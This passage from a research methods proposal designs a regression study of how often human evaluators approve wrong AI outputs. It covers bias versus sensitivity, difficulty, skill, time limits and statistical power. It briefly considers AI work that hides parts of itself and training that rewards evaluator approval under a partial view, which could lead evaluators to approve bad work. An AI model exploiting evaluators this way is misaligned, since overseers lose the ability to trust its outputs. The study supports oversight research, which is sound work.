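R is +½ for a right output and −½ for a wrong one. X stands for each predictor in turn (the five properties, difficulty, evaluator skill and time), and each predictor has its own c and d. Because z is the function used to calculate sensitivity, b is the evaluator's sensitivity when every X is zero. A positive c means the predictor makes people more likely to approve any output, right or wrong, and a negative d means it makes them worse at telling right from wrong. The model would also need separate terms for each task and evaluator,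 because some tasks are unusually hard to judge and some people approve more than others.

Suppose an evaluator normally approves 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones. If hiding part of the work has a d of −0.5 and no other effect, they will approve 85% of right outputs and 50% of wrong ones. If it instead has a c of +0.5, they will approve 96% and 60%. The false positive rate rises in both cases, but the evaluator becomes worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones only in the first.

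Whether difficulty predicts evaluators' mistakes could depend on how researchers measure it. One possible measure is the time a person takes to do the task, but this varies with the person. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) shows that time is also an uneven guide to difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time.

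A better measure of difficulty for this purpose would be how often a separate group of people can solve the task with full information. Measuring how hard the output is to check from the evaluator's limited view would count the effect of the missing information as difficulty, so partial observability would seem not to matter.

Researchers should set time limits at random, since people who choose their own pace may spend longer on the tasks they find hardest. They could measure evaluators' skill with a separate test in the same subject. They could also add what the evaluator has heard about the AI's accuracy as a predictor to cover trust, and how often experts with no time limit agree about the work to cover unclear criteria.

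The study would need many tasks. In the code review experiment, error rates on very similar tasks had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. If the study had the same spread and used 100 tasks, half of them with a given property, the estimated effect of that property would have a standard error of about 3.6 points. The standard error would be larger if the properties often occurred together. If the other predictors explained half of the variation in a property, it would be about 5 points, and the study could reliably detect only effects of around 14 points or more.

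The fairest test is to compare how well two models predict both error rates in a domain that was not used to fit them. One model would include only difficulty, skill and time, and the other would add the five properties. If the second model predicted both rates better across several domains, the five properties would be worth including. If it did no better, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out all but small effects, difficulty, skill and time would be enough. A statistically nonsignificant result alone would not count against the properties, because a small study could easily miss a real effect.

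The properties could also matter mainly in combination. For instance, the theorem about hidden information predicts particular trouble when an evaluator has a partial view and training rewards their approval. The regression should therefore include an interaction term for partial observability and adversarial pressure. Without it, the regression might show two modest effects and miss the case where evaluators are most likely to approve bad work.
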